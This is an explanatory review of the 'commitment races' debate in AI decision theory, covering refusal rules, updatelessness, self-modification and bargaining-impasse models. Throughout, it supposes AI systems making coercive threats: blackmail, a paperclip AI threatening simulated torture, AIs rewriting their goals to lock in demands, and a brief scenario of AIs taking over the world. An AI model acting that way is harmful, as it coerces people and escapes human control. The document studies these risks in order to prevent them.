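Now suppose B sincerely thinks a fair deal is 11 for A and 13 for B. Agreeing to this would reward B for having a skewed idea of fairness. But A can safely agree to 10 for itself and 11 for B, because B then gets less than the 12 it would get under A's idea of a fair deal. B can agree for the same reason, since A gets less than the 11 B thinks is fair. Both do better than the 8 they would get by fighting.

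To find such a compromise, each agent writes down a list of outcomes, beginning with the one it thinks is fair. Each further outcome is worse for both, and worse for the agent writing the list than for the other. Yudkowsky's sample list begins with 100 each, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. Suppose A uses this list, while B thinks that 97 for A and 103 for B would be fair. Then the lists might run as follows, with A's payoff first:

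| | A's list | B's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fair outcome** | 100, 100 | 97, 103 |
| **First concession** | 98, 99 | 96, 101 |
| **Second concession** | 96, 98 | 95, 99 |
| **Third concession** | 94, 97 | 94, 97 |

They settle on 94 for A and 97 for B. B would have got 100 by accepting A's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by claiming 103. A would have got 97 by accepting B's idea, so it gains nothing by insisting on 100. Their disagreement wastes 9 of the 200 points. If the lists become too unfair before they meet, the agents stop without a deal.

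Random refusal has the same effect when the only choices are to take a deal or leave it. A $6 demand that succeeds five times in six is worth about $5 to the proposer and $3.33 to the responder, so it works like a concession on the responder's list. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, generalizes the idea to games with any number of players, each with a set of outcomes it doesn't consider exploitative.

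Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that each agent should get the share the other thinks is fair for it. In the example, A would get 97 and B would get 100, so both would do better than under the stepwise procedure. Neither could gain by exaggerating its own claim, because that would affect only what the other gets.

However, each agent would do equally well whether or not it exaggerated. One commenter objected that an indifferent agent might as well be spiteful, and that even a slight error or a little malice could lead it to leave the other with very little. Yudkowsky adds that if a few agents in a population are exploitable, others have a reason to skew their ideas of fairness, and when two of the skewed agents meet, they destroy a lot of value. Some waste seems necessary to keep agents honest. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong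 had earlier proved that no bargaining rule can avoid waste entirely while giving agents no incentive to lie about their preferences.

### Sophistication and information

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to behave so that an opponent gains nothing by being more sophisticated than they are, and so that they aren't tempted to outdo the opponent either. Both only need to be clever enough to see the point of behaving that way. He denies that they would compete to think further ahead, with one agent picking a policy, another picking a policy that exploits the first, and so on. Kokotajlo's critics and allies both tend to picture bargaining this way.

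The refusal rule has this property in the simple cases, since even a clever demander can't get more than $5 from a responder who sticks to it. Against an opponent that plays the ladder game, Yudkowsky would refuse every offer below $9. No level of sophistication would let the opponent change this, so it would offer $9. An agent that always makes the best of its opponent's policy can therefore be exploited by wise agents as well as foolish ones.

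He also rejects the idea that an agent might need to avoid learning things. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. In the puzzle about the trillionth digit of pi, for instance, an agent that will pay when asked can safely calculate the digit first.

The same goes for the strong reasoner that settled for $1 after predicting that its simple-minded opponent would never budge. If it had followed the refusal rule, it would have accepted with a probability of about 5/9 whether or not it had studied its opponent. The opponent's designer would then have had no reason to rely on the reasoner's skill at prediction. So an agent that trusts itself to handle information well has no need to commit itself before learning about its opponent.

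Yudkowsky allows one exception, in which one agent punishes another for having learned something. He thinks the punisher would normally lose by doing so. In DiGiovanni's trusted-server example, however, Alice gains by demanding more from Bob because he looked, provided she is right that he is ready to concede. Bob can remove her motive only if he never concedes more after looking and she knows this. Soto also objects that an updateless agent must decide in advance which facts to act on, and its prior may lead it to decide badly.

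Neither claim rests on a finished theory. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived his solution to the Ultimatum Game from first principles, and in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post he agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He had been describing properties a good solution should have. He is more confident that a solution exists than that he has found it, partly because programs that can read each other's code turned out to be able to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But that game is symmetrical, so the players don't have to agree on who should get more.

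### Is there any hurry?

Knight Lee (2025), in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), agrees that an agent should commit before it finds out what others have committed to, but sees no reason to do it quickly. In acausal bargaining, an agent learns about another's commitments by simulating it, so it can take as long as it likes to decide on its own commitments before running the simulation. The only other deadline is the point at which its decision has used so much computation that no other agent could simulate it, and that point is a long way off.

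In Kokotajlo's account, agents have to choose between thinking and committing early. If Lee is right, they can do both, because they can think about game theory, fairness and their own values for a thousand years and still commit before looking at any other agent.

Capable agents may still commit to incompatible demands, so Lee designs the commitments to limit the damage if they conflict. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie and leaving the other no more than 49. At first each takes 50. Each then destroys 1 percentage point of the other's share, which leaves both with 49. Each has also committed to destroying a further half point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both are now 2 points short, so each destroys 1 more point and both have 48. They are then 3 points short, which raises the further destruction from 1 point to 1.5 and leaves both with 47.5.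 The shares keep shrinking by smaller amounts, next to 47.25, and approach 47 each.

The demands overlapped by 2 points, and the agents lost 6 points of pie between them. That is tolerable. But under the same rules, each extra point that both demand costs each of them 3 points. If both demanded 55 percent, they would end with 35 each, and if both demanded two-thirds, nothing would be left. Lee expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps. (If the demands leave some pie over, backup commitments divide the rest.)

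The second round of destruction makes greedy demands risky. Without it, an agent could demand 70 percent in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30. If the gamble failed, its opponent would cut it back to 49 percent. It couldn't have got more from that opponent anyway, so it would have risked nothing by being greedy.

Lee became less confident within days. On 13 April 2025 he gave the argument a 75 percent chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine another agent accurately while still deciding what to do. Three days later he announced a potentially fatal flaw in it.

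The flaw concerns opponents that have made themselves completely rigid, which Lee calls rocks with ultimatums. Suppose an agent refuses all unfair demands except those from an opponent that became a rock before it could have known about the exception. Yielding to such an opponent saves the agent from a destructive fight, and it doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because the exception excludes everyone who would do so in response to it. Sensible agents therefore appear to have a good reason to add the exception. But if they do, the winners are those that turn themselves into rocks early, before they have thought about how others will react, which brings back the commitment race.

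Lee now defends the pie scheme on narrower grounds, as a way to stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster. He no longer relies on the claim that agents can easily avoid being influenced by one another.

### Rocks, robots and boulders

A commenter on Lee's post gave a different answer to the rock, arguing that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to be unfair, even if nothing capable of deciding remains. If an agent turns itself into a rock to get $9, the responder is really bargaining with the agent that made that choice. Hiding where their rocks came from wouldn't help such agents either, because if most rocks that made demands were the remains of greedy agents, responders would learn to suspect every rock.

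Lee thought this might be a better account than his own. But he worried that a refusal can deter only an agent that considers it, and that a simple agent may be unable to predict what a far more complex one will do. He came to think a simple agent might manage this, because even a complex mind may decide by simple rules that a simple mind can imagine.

Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between natural obstacles and designed ones. A farmer should not turn down a harvest because the amount of grain is "unfair." But if someone has built a robot that rejects every offer below $9, a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55 percent of the time. If agents made an exception for simple machines, any agent that could modify itself would turn itself into one.

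In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin (2024) applies random refusal to threats in general. He concludes that advanced AIs and aliens would usually coordinate and that practically no commitment races would happen. One commenter pointed out that a driver swerves when a boulder rolls towards her, so agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that she should swerve if the boulder fell off a hillside, but not if someone rolled it because they expected drivers to swerve. Similarly, a tenant pays rent because the landlord would rather have a paying tenant, so Parfit would call eviction a warning rather than a threat.

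This is a sensible distinction, but a driver with a boulder coming towards her may not have time to find out where it came from. Similarly, an AI that meets a rigid opponent may know little about who designed that opponent or what the designers expected. Another commenter gave the familiar human example of a company whose complaints staff have no authority to offer refunds. In that case, the customer can at least work out who set the policy.

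Haggling causes another difficulty. If an agent applies the refusal rule to each offer separately, a greedy opponent can start with an outrageous demand and lower it after each refusal. Samin's example is an opponent that demands $9, succeeds half the time, and otherwise settles for $5. It gets $7 on average and leaves the agent with $3. He proposes refusing such an opponent's early offers and applying the rule only to its final one. But an opponent may have an honest reason to return with a better offer, such as a failed deal elsewhere, and nobody in the discussion found a rule that allows for this without being exploitable.

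### Behind a veil of ignorance

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested a more ambitious way to avoid commitment races, in a thread about how idealized agents might merge into one. He supposes that the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of the original agents' goals, and that those agents bargain over the weights while honouring whatever their earlier selves would have committed to. This starts a race, because each agent wants its earlier self to have committed to accepting only a good deal.

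Ngo's solution has agents honour a second set of commitments, the ones each would have chosen without knowing its own identity or goals. (This is the "veil of ignorance", which the philosopher John Rawls made famous as a test of whether a society is just.) An agent behind the veil could turn out to be on either side of any future conflict, so it would not want destructive races to happen.

An agent that doesn't know its own values or place in the world still needs a prior to reason from. Ngo proposes that the agents choose one that clearly favours nobody and that many kinds of agent can easily reason about. He admits that doing this would take an impossible amount of computation.

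Soto replied that there may be several such priors. If so, one may be slightly better for A than the others, and A can commit early to accepting only that one. The race then starts again over which prior to use.

He also doubted that an agent behind the veil would always reject aggression. Suppose it could turn out to be either a powerful agent or a weak one, and the powerful agent's utility grows exponentially with its number of paperclips. The powerful agent's gains could then outweigh the weak agent's losses, so aggressive commitments would look worthwhile from behind the veil. Ngo asked why that would be a problem, since it seems to be the best outcome overall. Soto answered that he cares about happy people and doesn't want to hand everything to whoever has the most extreme preferences. An AI with ordinary goals might object in the same way once it learned its goals.

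Even so, the veil shows that agents would need to share both a starting point and a willingness to be impartial to avoid races this way. Soto gives good reasons to doubt that intelligence alone would supply both.

### Too foolish to be dangerous

A much simpler argument for optimism, which Kokotajlo considers in *The Commitment Races problem*, doesn't require anyone to solve bargaining. An AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would presumably fall for many other appeals to act before it's too late. Anyone could rush it into bad decisions, so it would never become capable enough to hurt people.

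Hasty commitments are not always as silly as falling for a salesman's "today only" discount, which weakens this argument. In the worked example of Chicken, an agent estimated a 5 percent chance that its opponent had committed, calculated correctly, and still crashed. The same kind of calculation could lead it to turn down the salesman. People can also be competent in general but bad at handling commitments. One reader of Kokotajlo's post knew of groups who tried hard to be rational but ended up retaliating against each other because they were following slightly different principles.

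Kokotajlo replies that it would be nice if dangerous AI systems never entered commitment races, but that we should not count on it. He accepts much of the rest of Yudkowsky's case. He says that an agent that refuses unfair demands even when refusing leaves it worse off isn't a narrow consequentialist as he uses the term, and he expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these situations gracefully. But he doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be among them.

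## The case that simple outcome-maximizers are trapped early

Kokotajlo's worry is about what an AI does before it becomes wise. He gave his reasons in a few lines of his reply to Yudkowsky, and they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Narrow consequentialism works well in tasks that involve only one agent, and in many that involve several, so an AI can become very capable while it still chooses this way.
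2. One of the first dangerous AIs may be a narrow consequentialist, either because its developers built it that way or because it picked up the habit from its surroundings while it was immature.
3. By the time this AI can rewrite itself into something wiser, it may already be thinking about commitment races.
4. It will choose the rewrite with its old decision procedure, which favours binding itself early.

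If all four premises are true, the AI may commit permanently to its demands before it has the judgement to choose them. Kokotajlo leaves the last premise unstated, but he needs it, because otherwise the AI could think about races as much as it liked and then rewrite itself sensibly. He claims only that the chance of such an AI isn't zero.

### How an AI could start out this way

In most tasks, an agent has no reason to care how its options came about. If a bridge is out, a program that plans delivery routes should pick the best remaining road, whether a flood or a vandal destroyed the bridge. The same is true of many dealings with other agents. A program that buys electricity for a small factory can take the market price as given, because nobody sets that price with the factory in mind. Ignoring where the options came from hurts the agent only when somebody has arranged them expecting it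 to choose the best one. An AI that rarely met such people in training, or met them only when little was at stake, could become very good at its work without learning to resist them.

Reading textbooks wouldn't correct it either. Kokotajlo writes that experts asked to explain rationality today would offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, or the game theorist's rule of responding best to one's opponents. He counts all three as narrowly consequentialist. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes causal decision theory as the academic standard, which statisticians, economists and game theorists also use under other names.

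In one thought experiment, an AI has grown rich by trading shares. A blackmailer gets hold of its source code, which lets him predict its behavior perfectly, and writes a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, the AI can stop it only by paying him $100 million within a day. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is sure the AI will pay. An AI that follows causal decision theory will pay once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The blackmailer predicts this and releases the virus. He would have left the AI alone if he had predicted that it would refuse to pay.

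An AI that follows evidential decision theory would pay here too, and would also fall for a stranger scheme. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the AI would answer a request for $100 million. He makes the request only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. When the request arrives, the AI treats its own payment as evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays, although paying can't prevent a scandal. It loses about $100 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that always refuses.

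Developers rarely write a decision theory into an AI, however, and training may or may not produce anything like a narrow consequentialist. Kokotajlo himself later wrote that realistic agents won't start out as narrow consequentialists unless someone deliberately builds them that way. He expects them to have learned or evolved some defences against exploitation. That weakens the second premise a good deal, though an immature system could still pick up the habit by imitation.

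Immature agents can learn to make threats. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. She understood how threats work well before she could tell which ones were worth making. No harm came of it because she could not bind herself to follow through, but an AI at a similar stage might be able to.

### Choosing a new procedure with the old one

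An AI considering a rewrite of itself can judge it only by its present procedure and forecasts. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a rational AI should change its goals only if it expects to do better by its current ones. This usually favours leaving them alone. An AI that wants paperclips will judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by whether it leads to more paperclips.

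Even an agent that cares only about money can have a reason to change its goals when other agents are watching. Like the responder who binds herself to refuse anything under $9, an agent that visibly can't stand getting less than $80 out of $100 will probably get at least $80, as Miller and colleagues point out. But if two agents both change their goals this way, they get nothing.

A formal result about agents on their own is more reassuring. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers an agent that can rewrite itself in any way at any time. It proves that this ability is harmless if the agent foresees how a rewrite would change its later behaviour and judges the future by its current goals. Such an agent will in effect leave itself as it is. But the proof assumes that the agent's observations depend on its actions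 in the world and not on how it has rewritten itself. This rules out anyone seeing the rewrite and responding to it, and in a commitment race an agent rewrites itself to get that response. So an agent with the foresight the paper recommends might keep its goals when it is alone and change them when it has rivals.

Self-modification might also change these agents for the better. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that follows causal decision theory and knows it will soon be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent stays as it is, both versions will defect, so before the copying it rewrites itself to cooperate, giving up causal decision theory. This is encouraging because it shows that an agent can see and correct a flaw in its own decision procedure.

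The correction is only partial. If the agent considers the same rewrite just after the copying, it declines, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. An agent like this will fix how it handles predictions that other agents have yet to make, except those based on what they already know about it. Suppose the blackmailer copied the AI's original code last week and hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. The AI would be better off turning itself into one that refuses to pay, since the blackmailer could work out from the old code that it would do this. But it reasons that nothing it does now can affect a prediction based on last week's code. If he is going to release the virus anyway, refusing would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the AI might even pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing the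 improvement. A comment in the discussion of *can you control the past* says that such an agent was "born with too dumb of a prior" to repair itself.

These results support the fourth premise by showing that an agent's first procedure can affect whatever the agent turns itself into. But they are about idealized agents, and they show an agent that remains too ready to give in, which is only half of Kokotajlo's picture. Such an AI would give everyone else a reason to commit early against it, though it wouldn't start a war by itself.

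Kokotajlo later described narrow consequentialism as a state that agents tend to leave once they understand commitment races. If an AI expects its opponents to exploit its habit of yielding, it has a strong reason to become something that doesn't yield. Whether this gets it out of the trap depends largely on what it becomes. It could adopt something like Yudkowsky's rule of refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, or it could fix a high demand and make sure that it never reconsiders.

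Perhaps the AI could avoid the choice by binding itself only to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have committed to. One reader of Kokotajlo's post described updatelessness in roughly these terms, as a power to travel back in logical time, so that an agent need not commit while it is young and ignorant. Kokotajlo replied that it is hard to say what the wiser version should know when it looks back, because it will "commit" to giving in to threats if it remembers they are coming, and to things that look stupid in hindsight if it forgets too much. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* identifies a related obstacle, that the early agent would have to hand control to a more powerful agent it doesn't understand. A cautious AI might prefer a crude rule that it can check itself.

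### When further thought looks like a risk

For an ideal agent with no rivals, free information is never bad on average, since the agent can ignore whatever turns out to be useless. But it can be bad for a narrow consequentialist with rivals, which knows it will give way if it learns that an opponent has already committed to a high demand.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI expects to divide 10 units of some resource with an opponent. It could bind itself now to a demand of 6. It guesses there is an 80 percent chance that the opponent will adapt, and that otherwise both will get nothing, so binding itself is worth 4.8 units on average. It could instead study the opponent first. They would then never clash, but the AI sees an even chance that the opponent has foreseen this and will demand 8, leaving the AI with 2. Otherwise each would get 5. Studying is therefore worth only 3.5 units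 on average, so the AI binds itself.

The AI's decision rests on its guess of 80 percent, and binding is the better choice only if the true figure is above about 58 percent. If it is really 50 percent, binding is worth 3 and the AI should have studied. Studying would have corrected the guess, but the AI has decided not to study. Being better at calculation wouldn't help, because the error is in a forecast it has chosen not to check.

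Two AIs in this position would both do better if both kept studying. Kokotajlo's comparison with the centipede game shows why they might stop anyway. Suppose they can study for up to ten months before they deal with each other. If they commit in the same month, each gets 1 for every month studied. If one commits first, it gets 3 more than the number of months studied by then, and the other yields and gets 3 less than that number. When both plan to study for all ten months, each expects 10. But an AI that expects this of its rival can commit after nine months and get 12. The rival can foresee that and commit after eight, and so on back to the beginning, where both commit before studying at all and get nothing.

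The backward reasoning leads to committing at once only if each AI is fairly sure that the other will follow it too. Suppose an AI thinks its rival will either commit at once or study for all ten months. If it puts the chance of a patient rival above one in four, it does better to plan on nine months of study than to commit at once. Expecting patience from others therefore protects an AI against rushing to commit, but an AI that assumes its rivals are narrow consequentialists like itself doesn't have that protection.

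### Why human restraint may not carry over

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society today, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several grounds for doubting that AI systems would avoid them for the same reasons. Two of these, discussed earlier, are that software can bind itself by changing its code and that others may find its commitments easier to believe than a person's.

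Being able to make credible commitments easily could prevent some conflicts. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that some wars happen because neither side can trust the other to keep a peace treaty, and AIs might solve that problem by building a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. But credibility doesn't help two agents that have already committed to incompatible demands without knowing about each other's commitments. Clifton adds that a modest improvement in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often.

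Kokotajlo also thinks that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than people. For instance, a program with copies in many data centres has less to fear from a counter-attack than a person at a known address. Reputation already counts for little when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, and it may influence an AI less than a person. The AI may doubt that there are other powerful agents who would bully it if it showed weakness, and would then have little reason to resist the first bully it meets.

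Miller and colleagues argue that the ability to rewrite oneself weakens reputation further. An agent that breaks a promise normally loses the trust of future partners, but an AI could regain it by visibly changing its goals so that it now hates breaking promises. Since it has less to lose by cheating, others will put less weight on its record. They may also start to distrust any AI that could have bound itself to be honest and didn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a first date where either person could cast a spell forcing themselves to tell the truth, and declining looks suspicious. This pressure could push an AI to bind itself even if it has no wish to bully anyone.

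Institutions, as well as good sense, restrain people. Kokotajlo notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. He takes some comfort from this, since AIs might create institutions too. But he also observes that brutal threats and damaging fights among humans happen mostly in anarchy. This suggests that the comparison with human society is least reassuring for the first few powerful AIs, which may have no government above them. Kokotajlo adds that we should want AIs to be less prone to such threats and fights than we are.

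Our inability to bind ourselves may also be a safeguard. Kokotajlo suggests that people are born with some commitments, such as the urge to take revenge on anyone who murders their family, and he wonders whether evolution "chose" not to let us add others at will. He is therefore relieved that he couldn't bind himself to his early resolution to be updateless. When readers asked what would have gone wrong, he had no clear example. He thought that every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led him to behave disastrously in some situation, and that the commitments he inherited had at least served his ancestors well. His reasoning is vague, but it fairly describes how a thoughtful person can want a permanent change and later be glad it was impossible.

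### Flexibility, knowledge and power

One reader objected that a consequentialist would be reluctant to bind itself, because commitments remove future options and a sensible agent knows its predictions are poor. People can break an oath if they must, though this does some damage to their reputation. An agent whose commitments are permanent should therefore be far more hesitant than a person.

Kokotajlo answers that agents will weigh the value of flexibility, just as they will weigh the value of learning more first, and still commit too early. Whether they do depends on the numbers. In the example with 10 units, binding came out ahead of studying by 1.3, so an AI that valued its flexibility at more than that would wait. However, flexibility is worth less than usual in a commitment race, because an opponent that knows the AI can still adapt has a reason to force it to adapt. The objection therefore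 shows that some narrow consequentialists won't rush to commit, but not that all of them will hold back.

The same reader argued that the race is really about knowledge. An agent that can predict the consequences of its commitments will choose better ones, so powerful agents should usually beat weak ones. Kokotajlo agrees that knowledge matters, but denies that more knowledge always means more power. An ignorant but committed agent can still beat a better-informed one that yields, as the simple program that demanded $9 beat the far better reasoner.

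*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* tells a story about such a defeat. In 2050, a flourishing civilization with a friendly superintelligence simulates other ways history might have gone. In some of them it finds an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI has guessed that somebody will simulate it, and threatens to simulate and torture them unless they make paperclips. Switching it off wouldn't help, because something like it may exist elsewhere. The people check its code, see that it would carry out the threat, and give in. They lose despite knowing far more about the AI than it knows about them, because they looked at it before deciding how to respond to threats.

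In both cases the ignorant agent wins only because the other one yields, so committing early is better than learning more first only if enough other agents yield.

The argument also depends on rivals being roughly comparable in strength. Another reader pointed out that a blackmailer can extract no more than the harm it can threaten, so a much stronger agent has little to fear from a weaker one's commitments. Miller and colleagues likewise think that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably leave its goals alone. Kokotajlo concedes that bargaining on Earth may not matter much if one AI gets far ahead of the others. He would still worry about acausal bargaining with agents elsewhere, but that concern is more speculative, and a reader who doubts that such bargaining is possible has less reason to worry about the early trap.

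### How confident Kokotajlo is

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't certain the problem was a big one, but that the stakes were high enough for it to deserve much more thought. He didn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. He feared that an AI with good values might get into so many fights with other value systems that we would wish we had built a paperclip maximizer instead. He wouldn't have been surprised if solving bargaining turned out to be even more important than giving AIs the right values.

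In later comments he called the situation "extremely messy, but not necessarily grim". If AIs took over the world and were only as good at bargaining as people are, he thought they would most likely talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually form a stable government. He actually expected AI societies to cooperate at least as well as dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional world whose people are exceptionally good at coordinating. He still ranked commitment races among his top priorities, possibly first, because he considered the remaining risk unacceptably high.

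Another reader asked why AIs that learn from people or defer to them should be better at this than people are. Humans often give in to threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo replied that AIs could in principle learn from people and still surpass them, but he agreed that AIs which defer to humans would be only about as competent as those humans. He thinks there is a good chance that such deference will be the reason if a really nasty conflict happens. He gives a similar, possibly larger, share of the blame to people building naive consequentialists, knowingly or not, and letting them loose.

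## The case that greater capability does not remove the problem

Kokotajlo worries about what an AI will do before it becomes wise, but three other researchers doubt that wisdom would be enough to solve the problem. DiGiovanni argues that two very intelligent agents can each make a sensible choice and still end up fighting. Soto argues that every agent, however clever, has to balance the benefits of learning about others against those of ignoring them. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, isn't sure that commitment races have a good solution even in theory. All three think the difficulty lies in the structure of bargaining, so agents won't outgrow it. None of them says that disaster is likely, and DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid it.

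### A fight as a reasonable gamble

Two intelligent agents seem to have no good reason to fight, because they could agree on the division they expect the fight to produce and share whatever it would have destroyed. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell calls this the "inefficiency puzzle" of war and compares it to an older puzzle about strikes, which cost workers and employers money they could have divided.

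Suppose two AIs want the same 100 units of a resource. A fight would destroy 20 units, and each AI has an even chance of winning the other 80. Each therefore expects 40 units from fighting, and both would do better with any split that gave each of them more than 40. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni gives two reasons why they might still fight.

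One reason capable AIs might still fight is private information. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units, and each privately puts its own chance of winning a fight at 70 percent. If each expects 56 units from fighting, after the costs, no split gives both that much. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Better methods of inspection might well solve this.

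The other reason remains even if the AIs agree on their chances. Every split from 40–60 to 60–40 is at least as good for both as fighting, so they still have to decide who gets the 20 units in between. A more destructive fight makes this range wider. If fighting would destroy everything, almost any split is better for both, even 99–1 in either AI's favor. So the prospect of a ruinous war should make the AIs more careful, but it also increases what each could win by committing successfully.

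An AI that waits may lose the chance to commit first, so both may lock in demands that add up to more than the 100 available. A better deal for both still exists, but each AI, hoping to win a larger share, has already given up the ability to accept it.

This makes the fight a failure in hindsight, but it doesn't show that either AI chose badly given what it knew beforehand. Similarly, people who insure a house that never burns down would have saved money without insurance, but they weren't foolish to buy it. Suppose an AI can safely ask for 50 units or gamble on asking for 90. If a fight would leave it with nothing, the gamble is better on average when the other AI's chance of giving way is above about 56 percent. If a fight would leave it with 40 units, a chance above 20 percent is enough. Greater intelligence may improve the AI's estimate of that chance, but how bad it considers a fight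 to be depends on its values.

### Impasse between rational bargainers

Economists have studied this kind of failure in models where every player is rational. Crawford (1982) published the first formal model of Schelling's ideas about commitment, and Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) restates it in a slightly simpler form. Two players bargain over a pie of size 1, and each announces a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for and share anything left over. If not, each player either sticks to their demand or accepts what the other offered. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie is worth, so each player is either free to back down or firmly committed. The players don't know their costs when they make their demands, and afterwards each learns only their own.

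Crawford showed that rational players may fail to agree in this game, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse when high costs are unlikely. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) Dutta finds that every equilibrium in his version carries this risk whenever the chance *q* of being bound is below one half. For any *q*, there is also an equilibrium in which the players lose the whole pie with probability *q*².

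The reasoning is easiest to follow in a variant where both costs become public before anyone has to back down. The threshold is the same there. Suppose *q* is 20 percent and both players plan to ask for half, but one considers asking for nearly everything. There is a 16 percent chance that this player will be bound and the other free, which would bring in almost the whole pie. There is an 80 percent chance that the greedy player will be free, and can then accept the half that the other offers. In the remaining 4 percent of cases both are bound and get nothing. The greedy demand is therefore worth at least about

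0.16 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.56,

which is more than the 0.5 from asking for half. Other compatible demands fail for the same reason, since at least one player gets half or less and would do better to ask for nearly everything.

In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) model two negotiators who know the size of the pie, know that both are rational, and can each make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost. Either one negotiator gets everything, or the two will probably fail to agree. The version published in 2008 also considers commitments that may fail by chance. Both negotiators then try to commit to taking the whole pie, and they reach an impasse whenever both commitments hold.

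The figures below illustrate why, using two players who would split the pie evenly if neither were bound by a commitment. They show one player's average share before subtracting the small loss from trying to commit.

| Chance that a commitment holds | Neither tries | Only this player tries | Only the other tries | Both try | Chance of impasse if both try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 4% |
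| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 81% |

Each player does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, but if both try, both end up worse off than if neither had. When commitments are fairly reliable, they lose most of what they are bargaining over. If commitments always held, a player whose opponent had committed to taking everything would gain nothing by committing too, and would give way to save the small cost of committing. When commitments can fail, that player has a reason to commit anyway, because the opponent's commitment might fail while their own holds.

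How far these results apply to AI systems depends on whether the models' assumptions hold for them. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, clashing attempts to commit may be unavoidable when the parties can make them only before negotiations begin and the attempts might fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen also assume that the size of a demand doesn't affect whether the other side backs down.

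Dutta drops that last assumption and finds much less conflict. In his model, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both players learn both costs almost exactly before choosing whether to stick to their demands. A greedy demand then makes the opponent less willing to back down. If backing down costs the opponent 0.2, an offer of 0.4 is worth accepting but an offer of 0.1 isn't. Dutta finds that players who face the same uncertain cost never end in impasse. If their costs are independent and tend to be high, they can settle on half each, and no equilibrium leads to impasse.

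His real-world example is the 2011 dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When they announced their incompatible demands, neither side knew how the public would react. Hazare then won so much support that he had a lot to lose by backing down. The government had less to lose, and it gave way. Two AIs might avoid a clash in the same way if they could see how firmly each was bound and at least one could still back down, but an AI that has permanently rewritten itself can't do so.

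Other models also end in agreement. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds that as commitments become less likely to hold, the players approach a generalized form of the Nash bargaining solution. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that players who are familiar with each other agree at once, and that when the penalty for backing down is extremely high, their agreement follows a different rule, the Kalai solution. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), the negotiators commit to incompatible offers but agree once one negotiator's commitment decays.

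People also tend to be less aggressive than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen found that responders who could bind themselves asked for less than proposers did in an ordinary Ultimatum Game, although both had the same incentives.

*Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) surveys this research and concludes that costly commitments which may fail can make waste unavoidable. This refutes the idea that rational agents who understand each other must reach a deal. But the models don't show that such agents usually fail to reach one, and small changes to how commitments work can turn near-certain impasse into immediate agreement.

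### Wanting the same outcome and wanting different ones

Both players in the table would be better off if neither tried to commit. DiGiovanni calls such situations collective-action problems, because the agents agree on a better outcome and only need a way to reach it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example.

Capable AIs might avoid the impasse in the table more easily than human negotiators could, because each AI could commit to hold back if and only if the other does. In the simplest version, a program cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. DiGiovanni points out that even an agent that follows causal decision theory can use such a program, as long as the two programs can read each other's code.

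In a bargaining problem, the agents want different outcomes. One might agree to hold back only in return for 60 percent of the total. The other would prefer that to an impasse, but would rather hold out for half. Even if both can make conditional commitments, they still have to settle which condition to accept. Even the Prisoner's Dilemma can become a bargaining problem, as in Yudkowsky's example of a program that would cooperate in only three rounds out of four.

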